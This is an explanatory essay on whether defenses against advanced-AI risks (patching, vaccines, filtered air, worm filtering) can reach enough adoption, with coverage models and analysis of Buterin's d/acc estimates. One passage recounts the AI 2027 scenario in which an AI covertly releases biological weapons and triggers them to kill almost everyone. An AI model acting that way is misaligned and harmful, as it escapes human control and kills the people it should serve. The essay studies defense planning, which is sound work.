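# Mass Adoption and Defensive Strategies for Advanced AI

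## Defensive strategies for advanced AI and the objection from adoption

Defensive strategies for advanced AI are plans to limit the harm that powerful AI systems could do, or could help people do, by making the likely targets harder to attack. The targets include computer networks, human bodies and public debate. The defenses include software with fewer flaws, filtered indoor air, vaccines, and tools that help readers recognize manipulation. Other approaches try to restrict who may build or use powerful AI, or to train AI systems to behave safely. Defensive strategies appeal to people who doubt that restrictions and training will work everywhere, because a good air filter protects a building's occupants from a pathogen no matter who made the pathogen.

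The objection from adoption is that defensive measures work only if enough people and organizations adopt them in time, and the record on software fixes, vaccines and protective tools gives reason to doubt that they will. If that doubt is sound, a society could possess every defense it needs and still be vulnerable to attack because too few have adopted them.

### The offense-defense balance

Most arguments for defensive strategies borrow the concept of the offense-defense balance from the study of war. The balance is the relative ease of attack and defense. Early writers applied it to the conquest of territory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes how later writers extended it to other kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks.

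The usual measure of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of costs. In an example that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, a state that must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor spending $1 million on its defense faces a balance of 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, likewise compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of those the defender has deployed. A situation is defense-dominant when protecting something costs less than attacking it successfully, provided the defender makes the effort, and offense-dominant when attacking costs less.

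Garfinkel and Dafoe put the ratio in a more general form. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

or the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker reaches S*. They turned the older fraction upside down so that a higher value means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third, and any value below 1 is defense-dominant.

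In this form, the balance can change with D, the amount the defender spends. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, extra resources let the attacker exploit places the defender has left uncovered, but at high levels the defender leaves almost no gaps. Their example is a wall along a border. A complete wall is far more than twice as good as half a wall, because an attacker facing half a wall goes around the end. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the open stretch.

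The ratio stops being informative at the very bottom of the scale. When D is zero, the ratio is zero, which is the best score a defender can get, yet any attacker who can pay the small cost of entry wins. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think a large share of companies invest too little for the balance to describe their situation. They call firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". They argue that studies of whether AI favors attack or defense are of little use to such firms, because those studies assume a defender who takes the risk seriously and can pay to reduce it soon enough. The definition of "defense-dominant" therefore depends heavily on its proviso about effort.

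Researchers disagree about whether AI favors offense or defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it often favors offense, because an attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one overlooked flaw and an engineered pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. It concludes that defense-dominant technology should spread widely and that catastrophic offense-dominant technology should not. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single verdict on the balance is feasible or even desirable. "Offense-defense balance" can refer to how likely states are to attack, how much damage an attack does, or how difficult it is, and a technology could shift one of these without the others. Lohn adds that the goal is still to push the balance further toward defense, whichever way it leans.

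### Strategies that rely on defense

People have long tried to favor defense over offense. In *Differential Technology Development*, the researcher Anders Sandberg gives the early example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to threatened cities.

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave the idea its modern form. Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and that bans are imperfect. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but with a weapon that copies itself in the wild, a single violation could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies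 and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He wanted defenses to be not only developed but "deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers", though he left open who would deploy them and how quickly.

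Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the proposal into a principle for research funders and regulators, who can change the relative timing of innovations. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology; Sandberg's example is the seat belt. Substitutes, such as solar power, deliver the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg also lists conditions for the approach to work, including "high diffusability", which means that the protective technology is available where people need it, falls in price and is accepted. The theory therefore treats adoption as one of several conditions.

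The best-known popular version is d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He introduced it in late November 2023 in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes passages that give his two main motives. Buterin did not expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the right technologies, and he distrusted plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that it will act wisely.

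Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained why the program combines defense, decentralization and progress by describing what happens when one is missing. Decentralized progress without an emphasis on defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control in the role of protector. Defense under central control makes the center itself a source of danger. A general slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. The technologies he favors include openly published vaccine designs, healthy indoor air, early detection of disease in wastewater, and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network write and rate corrections to posts.

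The emphasis on decentralization matters for the objection because it leaves fewer ways to make people adopt a defense. Buterin counts the Covid vaccine mandates among the mistakes of central control because of the political backlash they caused. A program that shares this view has to rely on free choice or on protection that works without any action by the person protected. Buterin's sketch of a pandemic in 2042 relies on both, and a later section examines its figures. In 2023, Nielsen raised the related problem that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and Buterin had not specified which changes to markets would correct this.

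Governments and researchers tend to use the broader notion of societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps a company resist, cutting off infected parts of a network helps it absorb the attack, and offline backups help it recover. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. They also identify an incentive problem similar to Nielsen's. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so each party has reason to invest less than would be good for everyone.

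Another strategy is to give defenders strong AI models before attackers have anything comparable. Bengio and colleagues write that governments can encourage AI companies to offer early and discounted access to people working on resilience, and that some developers already reserve certain cybersecurity and biology products for vetted organizations. How much the head start helps depends on what defenders do with it. If a security team uses an early model to find a thousand flaws, but the owners of the affected systems have repaired only two hundred by the time everyone else gets the model, attackers can still find the other eight hundred.

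### From invention to upkeep

The last example shows that finding a remedy is different from having it in place, though discussions of defense often confuse the two. Getting a defense in place takes five steps. Someone has to invent it, someone has to make it available, and then the people who need it have to adopt it, use it correctly and keep using it. An ordinary software patch, such as a change that removes a security flaw from the program that runs company mail servers, goes through all five.

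1. Invention. A researcher or an AI system finds the flaw, and a programmer writes code that removes it. AI already helps here: Murphy and Stone cite a case in which Google used it to find a bug in SQLite, a database engine, that human reviewers had missed.
2. Availability. The vendor publishes the patch, usually for the versions it still supports. A company running a version from ten years ago may have to replace the whole program first.
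3. Uptake. An administrator at each company decides to install it. Murphy and Stone quote a British government finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. (A policy is a rough guide to practice, since some firms without one patch quickly and some with one do not.)
4. Correct use. The administrator has to patch every mail server, including the one in the branch office that nobody remembers, and restart each so that the new code runs. The patch can also bring in a fresh flaw of its own.
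5. Upkeep. A year later a technician restores a server from an old backup and the flaw is back. In the meantime other flaws have come to light, each with its own patch.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch is available for 90% of the machines that need it, owners install it promptly on 70% of those, 90% of the installations are correct, and 90% of the correct ones are still in place after a year. The share of machines protected is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 51%, even though every step had a success rate of at least 70%. Uptake is the act of installing the patch, while coverage is the share of machines protected at a given moment, which determines how many remain open to attack.

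A legal requirement does not guarantee the later steps either. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. The locks were mandatory, but Sandberg recounts that the military resented them, was years late in putting them into service, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

Separating invention from adoption makes it easier to see what a piece of evidence supports. For example, a demonstration that AI can write a working patch in minutes is evidence about invention, but it doesn't show how long a hospital will take to install the patch.

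### The objection in five premises

The objection concludes that defensive strategies cannot be society's main protection against the dangers of advanced AI. It is compatible with thinking them worth pursuing. Stated in full, it has five premises:

1. Defensive strategies need high coverage. How high depends on the type of defense, which is the subject of "How much adoption a defense needs". "What published defense plans assume about adoption" compares the answer with the plans themselves.
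2. Voluntary uptake has usually fallen short of that level. The record and its causes fill three sections: "Why organizations leave known flaws unpatched", "Why individuals skip protective tools" and "Why people refuse or postpone vaccines". "What has raised adoption" covers the exceptions and the measures behind them.
3. The shortfall will do grave harm. Societies have lived with unpatched computers and unvaccinated people for decades, so this premise needs a reason why advanced AI would make the same gaps far more dangerous. "Why low adoption has been survivable so far" looks for one.
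4. AI will not close the gap in time. The same systems that raise the danger might install patches, design better vaccines or persuade the reluctant, and "Whether AI can close the adoption gap itself" weighs how much of this is likely.
5. No design that needs few adopters can replace the defenses that need many. If a handful of companies could protect everyone else by changing their own products, the habits of the majority would matter much less. "Defenses that need few adopters" tests this.

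The argument needs all five premises. If a strategy requires high adoption (1) and gets low adoption (2), there is a shortfall, but the shortfall defeats the strategy only if the resulting harm is grave (3) and neither AI (4) nor a different design (5) removes it. The premises can also hold in one field and fail in another. A person might accept the argument for vaccines but reject it for web browsers, because most browsers update themselves.

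A separate argument supports the words "in time" in (4). The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They told him that half a century would be enough to build good defenses, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. On that schedule, they said, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous ones. The critics were talking about building defenses, but their argument applies even more strongly to adoption, because much of the work of spreading a defense starts only after it is built.

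There is also some evidence that attackers can adopt AI more easily than defenders. According to Bengio and colleagues, defenders face barriers to adopting AI-powered security tools because no standard methods exist for assuring the tools' quality, and attackers face no such constraint. Before a hospital lets an automated tool change anything, it needs to know that the tool will not shut down the intensive care ward, whereas a criminal whose tool crashes can try another target. This supports (4) for the organizations where failure would do the most harm. The support is limited, since agreed testing standards would lower the barrier, and a company with less at stake can accept an imperfect tool today.

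## How much adoption a defense needs

How much adoption a defense needs depends on how the efforts of separate people and organizations combine. Some defenses need everyone to adopt them, which is more than the high coverage assumed in the objection, because one unprotected party in a thousand is enough to let an attacker in. Others don't need high coverage, because one competent team can protect everybody.

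### Four kinds of defense

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to explain three ways of combining effort, taken from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose two builders exert efforts x1 and x2. In the total effort case, they work on one wall and its overall strength decides whether it holds, so the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts, x1 + x2. In the weakest link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, so safety depends on the smaller effort, min(x1, x2). In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so safety depends on the larger effort, max(x1, x2). A fourth kind of defense is private, where each party's effort protects only that party.

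The tetanus vaccine is a private defense. Tetanus comes from bacteria in soil and does not spread between people, so the vaccine protects a gardener who gets it whatever the neighbors do, and it gives the neighbors no protection. The vaccine works without a minimum level of coverage. If 30% of people take it, those people are protected and the rest remain at risk.

For a weakest-link defense, imagine 1,000 contractors who each hold a copy of the same secret design. A thief needs only one copy. If each contractor patches a certain flaw with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them have patched is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. On average ten contractors are still open to the thief. For even a 50% chance that nobody is, each would have to patch with probability 99.93%. (This assumes that the contractors succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on one service company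 that patched either everyone or no one, the chance would be 99%.)

Cleaner indoor air is closer to a total-effort defense. Each school or office that filters its air slightly reduces a city's flu transmission, and no single building determines how severe the flu season is.

Finding and patching a software flaw is best-shot, because once one team has written a correct patch, a second team's patch for the same flaw adds almost nothing. Installing the patch may be private, weakest-link or total-effort, depending on the attack. The same product can therefore need only one team to develop it but nearly everyone to install it. Many real defenses also fall between the pure types. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses softer versions called weaker-link and better-shot, and lists the control of computer viruses among its examples.

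The types also differ in who does the work. In Varian's model of total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything, the others free ride, and the total is less than the group's optimum. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort. If parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable, because one is likely to have very low costs, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because one is also likely to have very high costs.

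Free riding is a smaller problem for weakest-link defenses, because a party that shirks loses the benefit along with everyone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments the prediction that free riding is least in weakest-link settings and greatest in best-shot ones. The usual danger for a weakest-link defense is therefore a member for whom protection costs more than it seems to be worth, such as a trailing-edge organization.

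### Critical coverage

Infections add a threshold to the total-effort case. Let R0 be the average number of people one case infects when nobody is protected. With an R0 of 4, one case leads to 4 and those lead to 16. Now suppose that a share c of the population has taken a vaccine with efficacy E, and that people mix at random. Each contact that would have transmitted the infection now fails to do so with probability cE, so one case infects on average

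R = R0 × (1 − cE)

others. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for c gives the critical coverage:

c = (1 − 1/R0) / E

*Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, gives the same formula and explains that E has to measure the effect on transmission. A vaccine that prevented illness but left people just as likely to catch and pass on the infection would have an E of zero. It would be a private defense, protecting only those who took it. The paper also describes proposed malaria vaccines that would have the reverse effect, blocking the parasite's development inside the mosquito without protecting the person who received the injection.

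| R0 | Efficacy | Share that must be immune | Critical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 67% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 67% | 111% (impossible) |
| 15 | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| 15 | 93% | 93% | just over 100% (impossible) |

The bottom two rows approximate measles. *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* reports that the measles vaccine is 93% effective after one dose and 97% effective after two. At an R0 of 15, one dose would not quite stop transmission even if everyone took it, while two doses would stop it even if about 4% of people went unvaccinated.

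In the second row, even if everyone took the 60% effective vaccine, each case would still infect 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others, so neither persuasion nor compulsion would be enough. Only a better vaccine or a second measure would help. Filters that cut transmission by a further fifth, for example, would lower the figure to 0.96, just under the threshold of 1. When a defense fails for this reason, the problem is its efficacy, and the objection about adoption does not apply.

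A defense that falls short of critical coverage cannot prevent an epidemic, but it can make one far smaller. In the standard mathematical model of an epidemic, an infection with an R0 of 3 eventually reaches 94% of an unprotected population. If everyone takes the 60% vaccine and it fully protects six recipients in ten, the infection still spreads, but it reaches only about 31% of the remaining four in ten, or 13% of the population. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that a defense below its threshold is useless.

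The formula gives a more precise threshold than anyone can know in practice, because R0 depends on how people live as well as on the germ. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculated critical coverage of 88% to nearly 100% for measles viruses with an R0 between 6 and 19, assuming 95% vaccine effectiveness. Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programs to be wary of target thresholds and to aim for 100%, knowing that they will not reach it.

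### When the unprotected live together

The derivation assumed that people mix at random, but people who skip a vaccine often live near each other, attend the same church or send their children to the same school. When an infection reaches such a group, the share of contacts who are unprotected is far higher than the national average.

Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, worked out how much this matters. They describe the clustering with a number h, which is 0 when people mix without regard to vaccination and 1 when vaccinated and unvaccinated people never meet. Of an unvaccinated person's contacts, a share 1 − c(1 − h) are unvaccinated too. With a perfect vaccine the infection can only travel among the unvaccinated, so it dies out when R0 times that share is below 1. This gives

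c = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − h)

For an R0 of 3, critical coverage is 67% with random mixing and 83% with an h of 0.2. Once h reaches 1/R0, everyone must be vaccinated. That threshold is one third for an R0 of 3 and only 0.07 for an R0 of 15. Hiraoka and colleagues also derived a version for imperfect vaccines, under which the 74% in the first row of the table rises to 87% when h is 0.2.

Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, got a milder result from a different model. They placed 100,000 simulated people on a map, varied how closely the unvaccinated clustered together, and introduced one case of a measles-like virus with an R0 of 15. Strong clustering raised the necessary level of immunity from 93% to about 96%. With 95% of people immune, between those two levels, the chance of an outbreak was close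 to zero without clustering and 23% with it. By their formula, clustering raises the necessary level much more for an infection with an R0 of 2.6, such as cholera, from 62% to 81%.

The two models differ on whether clustering can make the threshold unreachable because they rest on different assumptions about the last people to hold out. Hiraoka and colleagues keep h fixed as coverage rises, so even in a tiny unvaccinated minority, a share h of each person's contacts is with other members of that minority. This fits a community that refuses as a body. Truelove and colleagues assume that an unvaccinated person's contacts are unvaccinated up to 1.7 times as often as the average person's, so when very few people are unvaccinated, they still make up a very small share of one another's contacts. That is closer to the situation of scattered families who happen to live somewhat closer together.

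According to *Measles Update*, about 90% of US measles outbreaks with 50 or more cases between 2001 and 2023 occurred in close-knit communities. *Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* reports that at the start of the large 2025 outbreak in West Texas, kindergarten vaccination coverage was 93.2% statewide but as low as 77.3% in one of the affected counties.

Clustering can help when a vaccine is imperfect, because it separates vaccinated people who can still be infected from the unvaccinated. In an example from Hiraoka and colleagues with an R0 of 3, 80% coverage and 75% efficacy, between 13% and 24% of the population is eventually infected, depending on h. Infections peak at an h of about 0.62 and fall again with stronger separation. *The impact of behavioral homophily and conformity on epidemic spreading in networks* (2026) also found a reversal for protective behavior that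 only a minority favors, where a little clustering among adopters can help but a lot is harmful.

Uneven coverage can lower the total that a defense needs if it is concentrated in the group that spreads infection most. Fine and colleagues imagine a population with two groups. Each case in the high-risk group infects five others in that group, and each case in the low-risk group infects one other. R0 is 5, so the simple formula gives a threshold of 80% of the whole population. But only the high-risk group can make an outbreak grow, so vaccinating 80% of that group would be enough. If that group made up a tenth of the population, only 8% of the population would need to be vaccinated.

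### Computer networks and their hubs

This unevenness is extreme in computer networks, where most nodes have a few links and a small number of hubs have thousands. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied how an infection spreads through such a network and how to stop it. In their model, an infected node infects its neighbors at a certain rate, recovers, and can then catch the infection again, like a computer that is cleaned but not patched.

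In this model, the role of R0 is played by λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where λ is the rate of spread along a link relative to the rate of recovery, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. Squaring gives hubs much more weight. A node with 1,000 links adds a million to the sum of squares, as much as 250,000 nodes with two links each. In the model's hub-dominated networks, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, so critical coverage, still 1 − 1/R0, approaches 100%. Random immunization fails because it leaves most hubs unprotected, and each can still infect thousands of neighbors.

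On networks with hubs, protecting the hubs first greatly reduces the share of nodes that need protection. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations with λ at 0.25, immunizing the most connected 16% or so of nodes eradicated the infection. When they immunized nodes at random on the same kind of network, the infection declined slowly, and they found no share short of everyone that would end it. On a comparison network whose nodes all had similar numbers of links, immunizing about 38% was enough, and choosing the best-connected nodes made no difference. On a real map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the level of infection by less than half, while immunizing a very small number of hubs was enough to prevent lasting infection.

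The claim that only total coverage suffices is strictly true only for an infinite network. Under Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation for finite networks, random immunization would need to reach roughly 80% of a million-node network at the same λ, which is still five times the share needed when hubs are immunized first. The larger practical difficulty is that somebody has to know which nodes are hubs and have the authority to protect them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concede that the Internet, which grew without a central plan, has no obvious body to do this.

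*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, tested the idea in simulations modeled on Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each machine infected with Code-Red sent ten probes a second to random Internet addresses. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine hit a new victim about once every 20 minutes at first.

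Moore and colleagues asked how quickly a containment system would have to react to keep the worm below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. They at first assumed that every machine on the Internet took part. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes, because it had to block each machine before that machine infected another. Blocking any message that contained the worm's code worked if the system reacted within two hours, because one sample of the code was enough to stop every copy. If the worm probed 100 times as fast, even the second method had to react within about two minutes.

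They then dropped the assumption that everyone took part. If a random 75% of networks filtered their own customers' traffic, with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. If the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried, the worm reached less than 5%. The ten largest providers carried almost 90% of the routes between infected and vulnerable machines. A few dozen well-connected adopters thus contained the worm better than thousands chosen at random. A later section covers how far defenders can rely on such choke points.

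The faster an infection spreads, the closer a defense has to come to complete coverage, even when the networks at the choke points have adopted it. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths that did not pass through any of those providers.

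### Coverage when the attack arrives

A defense that will eventually protect 90% of machines may protect very few of them on the day it matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of owners will install a patch in the end and that half of those who have not yet done so act in each 30-day period. Coverage is then

c(t) = 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

after t days. It is 6% on the third day, 45% on the thirtieth and 79% on the ninetieth. If the critical coverage is 74%, the machines are collectively safe from about the 75th day onward. An attacker who is ready on the third day faces almost no defense, and the 90% that adoption will one day reach is irrelevant to the result.

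Coverage can also fall after it has risen. Immunity wanes, children are born without it, and technicians restore old systems from backups. Fine and colleagues note that even when vaccination programs succeed, people who escaped infection only because others were immune remain fully susceptible. Their numbers build up as they grow older, which has led to measles and mumps outbreaks among university students.

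Responding faster can make up for some missing coverage. If a machine infected with Code-Red infects one new victim every 20 minutes and stays infected for a day, R0 is 72 and the critical coverage is 98.6%. If owners or an automatic system could disinfect and secure each machine within an hour, R0 would be 3 and the critical coverage 67%. Moore and colleagues report that in the actual outbreak, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most hosts.

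Partial coverage gives defenders more time to respond. In the simple model that Moore and colleagues use, a worm spreads at a speed proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. Code-Red took about four hours to infect half of them. If owners had patched 90% of them beforehand, the worm would have taken about a day and a half to infect half of the rest. Without intervention, it would still have eventually infected nearly all the unpatched machines, but engineers would have had an extra day to act.

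*The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* found something similar for human disease. It simulated measles in California, including tracing the contacts of the first cases. Coverage of 80% prevented outbreaks when unvaccinated people were spread out, but preventing them at every level of clustering took about 95%. The simple formula gives a threshold above 90% at the usual estimates of R0 for measles, even with random mixing. Quick public health work can therefore lower the vaccine coverage needed, at least while cases are few enough to trace.

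### Attackers who choose their targets

The arithmetic of critical coverage depends on infections not being aimed at weak spots. Someone who releases a pathogen deliberately can start in the least protected community and infect many people at once. With an R0 of 15 and 95% of people immune, each case infects 0.75 others on average, so one initial case leads to about four cases in total, including the first. A thousand initial cases would lead to about 4,000. Coverage above the threshold still prevents runaway growth, but it offers much less protection against the initial attack.

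Computer worms can select their targets too. The 20-minute figure for Code-Red is for a worm that guesses targets at random. Moore and colleagues describe proposed "flash worms" that would carry a complete list of vulnerable machines and might infect them in minutes or less.

The analogy is weakest when the attack does not spread from victim to victim. If a criminal gang scans the Internet for unpatched hospitals, patching the neighbors of an unpatched hospital does not protect it. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to Varian's three cases to describe this situation. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) explains that in this game the attacker always compromises the least-defended target and does no damage to the others.

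A measles vaccine also protects the recipient's neighbors, but in a weakest-target game, one party's defense can put others at greater risk. A hospital that patches may send a gang to the hospital next door. Suppose the gang can carry out ten break-ins a month and 1,000 hospitals are vulnerable. If 900 patch, the gang still has 100 targets and the number of break-ins stays at ten. Adoption reduces the total only once fewer than ten vulnerable hospitals remain, unless the remaining targets are so poor that the gang gives up earlier. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) finds that incentives become especially perverse when one party has little to lose, and that the resulting defenses are very ineffective.

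If any single breach ruins everyone, as with the contractors and the secret design, the attacker's freedom to choose is worth even more. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a contest in which a defender with budget X has to hold n points and an attacker with budget Y needs to take one. Whoever commits more to a point wins it. The attacker's best strategy is to put everything on one point chosen at random, and the defender's is to spread resources evenly over all of them. The defender's chance of holding every point is then

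X / (2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise.

With equal budgets, a defender protecting n points has the same chance of success as one protecting a single point against an attacker n times as rich. The defender succeeds half the time with one point and 5% of the time with ten. To keep the same chance as points are added, the defender needs a budget that grows in proportion to the number of points.

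A defense can therefore be cheap and effective at every point and still fail as a whole. Suppose that a dollar of protection at any one point cancels five dollars of attack, which would make each point clearly defense-dominant. With equal budgets, the defender would hold one point 90% of the time but all ten only 25%. The model assumes that all points are equally exposed and that an attacker needs to take only one. The second assumption does not hold for a network divided into sections so that a breach in one does not open the rest.

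Attackers also weigh effort against reward, which is a reason for less pessimism. In Varian's model of one defender and one attacker, the attacker gives up if its cost of effort, relative to the value of the prize, is higher than the defender's. The defender then needs only enough effort to keep the attacker from trying. A defense against such an attacker does not have to be perfect or universal, but it must leave no target worth attacking.

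## What published defense plans assume about adoption

Published plans for defending society against advanced AI usually describe what people should build, but not how many people must use it. When a plan gives no figure, the effect it expects often implies one. Buterin, for example, has described both a scenario in which defenses stop a pandemic and the size of the effect he hopes for.

### The 2042 pandemic

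In Buterin's sketch, a day after scientists identify the sequence of a new virus, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it from one breath or from 15 minutes of indoor air. Instructions for making a vaccine should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first and rely on widespread air filtering and ventilation. Two months later the pandemic is over, although simulations had suggested the disease might be five times worse than Covid. About 60% of people had followed a simple protocol of putting on a mask when the tester detected the virus around them and staying home if they tested positive. Together with the filtered air, this pushed the average number of new infections per case below 1.

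The 60% is only part of the assumption, because the filtered air did some of the work and Buterin gives no figure for how much of the air people had filtered. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that following the protocol cuts what an infected person passes on by two thirds and halves a healthy person's chance of catching the virus. (Both numbers are illustrative.) If 60% of people follow it and everyone mixes at random, the share of transmission that remains is

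(1 − 0.6 × 2/3) × (1 − 0.6 × 1/2) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

For a virus with an R0 of 3, that leaves each case infecting 1.26 others, so filtered air has to remove 21% of the remaining transmission to stop the spread. It has to remove 60% if the R0 is 6, and 84% if the R0 is 15. Against the same virus, having 60% of people follow the protocol could therefore be enough in a country that filters most of its indoor air but far too few in one that filters hardly any.

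Reaching 60% is also difficult because each person has to own a tester, install the update, have a mask at hand and act on the warning. If the same proportion drops out at each step, 88% of the people who reach a step must complete it for 60% to follow the protocol. The sketch could work even if a large minority ignored the protocol, which makes it less demanding than measles vaccination, but nearly nine in ten people would have to own a device that hardly anyone owns today.

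### The 18-fold estimate

Six months later, Buterin gave numerical estimates for the defenses themselves in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in 2030, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

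Buterin replied that several defenses could multiply one another's effects. He suggested a fourfold cut in transmission from cleaner air, a threefold cut from testing that lets infected people know immediately that they need to quarantine, and a 1.5-fold cut from strengthening the immune defenses of the airways. Together these give an 18-fold cut, within his range of "perhaps 10-20x". That would be enough to stop even measles, since it would reduce an R0 of 15 to 0.83. He did not say how widely any of the three defenses would have to be adopted to achieve its cut.

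Suppose the factors describe what each measure does where people use it, and let c be the share of transmission that each one reaches. Cleaner air removes three quarters of the transmission it reaches, so it leaves 1 − 3c/4 of the total. The other two measures leave 1 − 2c/3 and 1 − c/3. If the three reach their shares independently, the fraction of transmission that remains is

(1 − 3c/4) × (1 − 2c/3) × (1 − c/3)

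| Coverage of each measure | Cut in transmission | New infections per case, R0 of 3 | New infections per case, R0 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6-fold | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 6.1-fold | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Halving coverage reduces the effect by much more than half. Stopping a disease with an R0 of 3 takes about 52% coverage of each measure, and stopping one with an R0 of 15 takes about 97%. The second figure is close to the critical coverage for two doses of measles vaccine, but all three measures would have to reach it. At an R0 of 15, even the weakest measure, the immune boost, is necessary. Without it, the other two cut transmission only 12-fold at full coverage, and the disease keeps spreading.

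Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The people who buy an air tester may well be the ones who already work in a filtered office and accept a new immune treatment. If all three measures reach the same half of transmission, the other half is unaffected and total transmission falls only 1.9-fold. The required coverage then rises to 71% for an R0 of 3 and 99% for an R0 of 15. Planners could instead direct testing and immune treatment to the half of transmission that cleaner air does not reach, in which case 50% coverage of each would produce a 4.2-fold cut.

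Better technology would also change the result, and Buterin thinks his figures are far from the theoretical optimum. Improving only one measure does little at middling coverage. If cleaner air cut transmission tenfold instead of fourfold, the total reduction at 50% coverage would rise only from 2.9-fold to 3.3-fold. Improving all three measures does much more. If each worked perfectly wherever people used it, about 60% coverage would stop a disease with an R0 of 15. A program that expects mediocre adoption therefore has a strong reason to make all three measures more effective.

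The calculation also assumes that c is the share of transmission covered, not the share of buildings. Filtering half of all buildings covers more than half of transmission if those buildings are crowded, and less if they are half-empty offices. The calculation ignores clustering, which would raise the required coverage, and assumes that all measures are in place when the outbreak starts.

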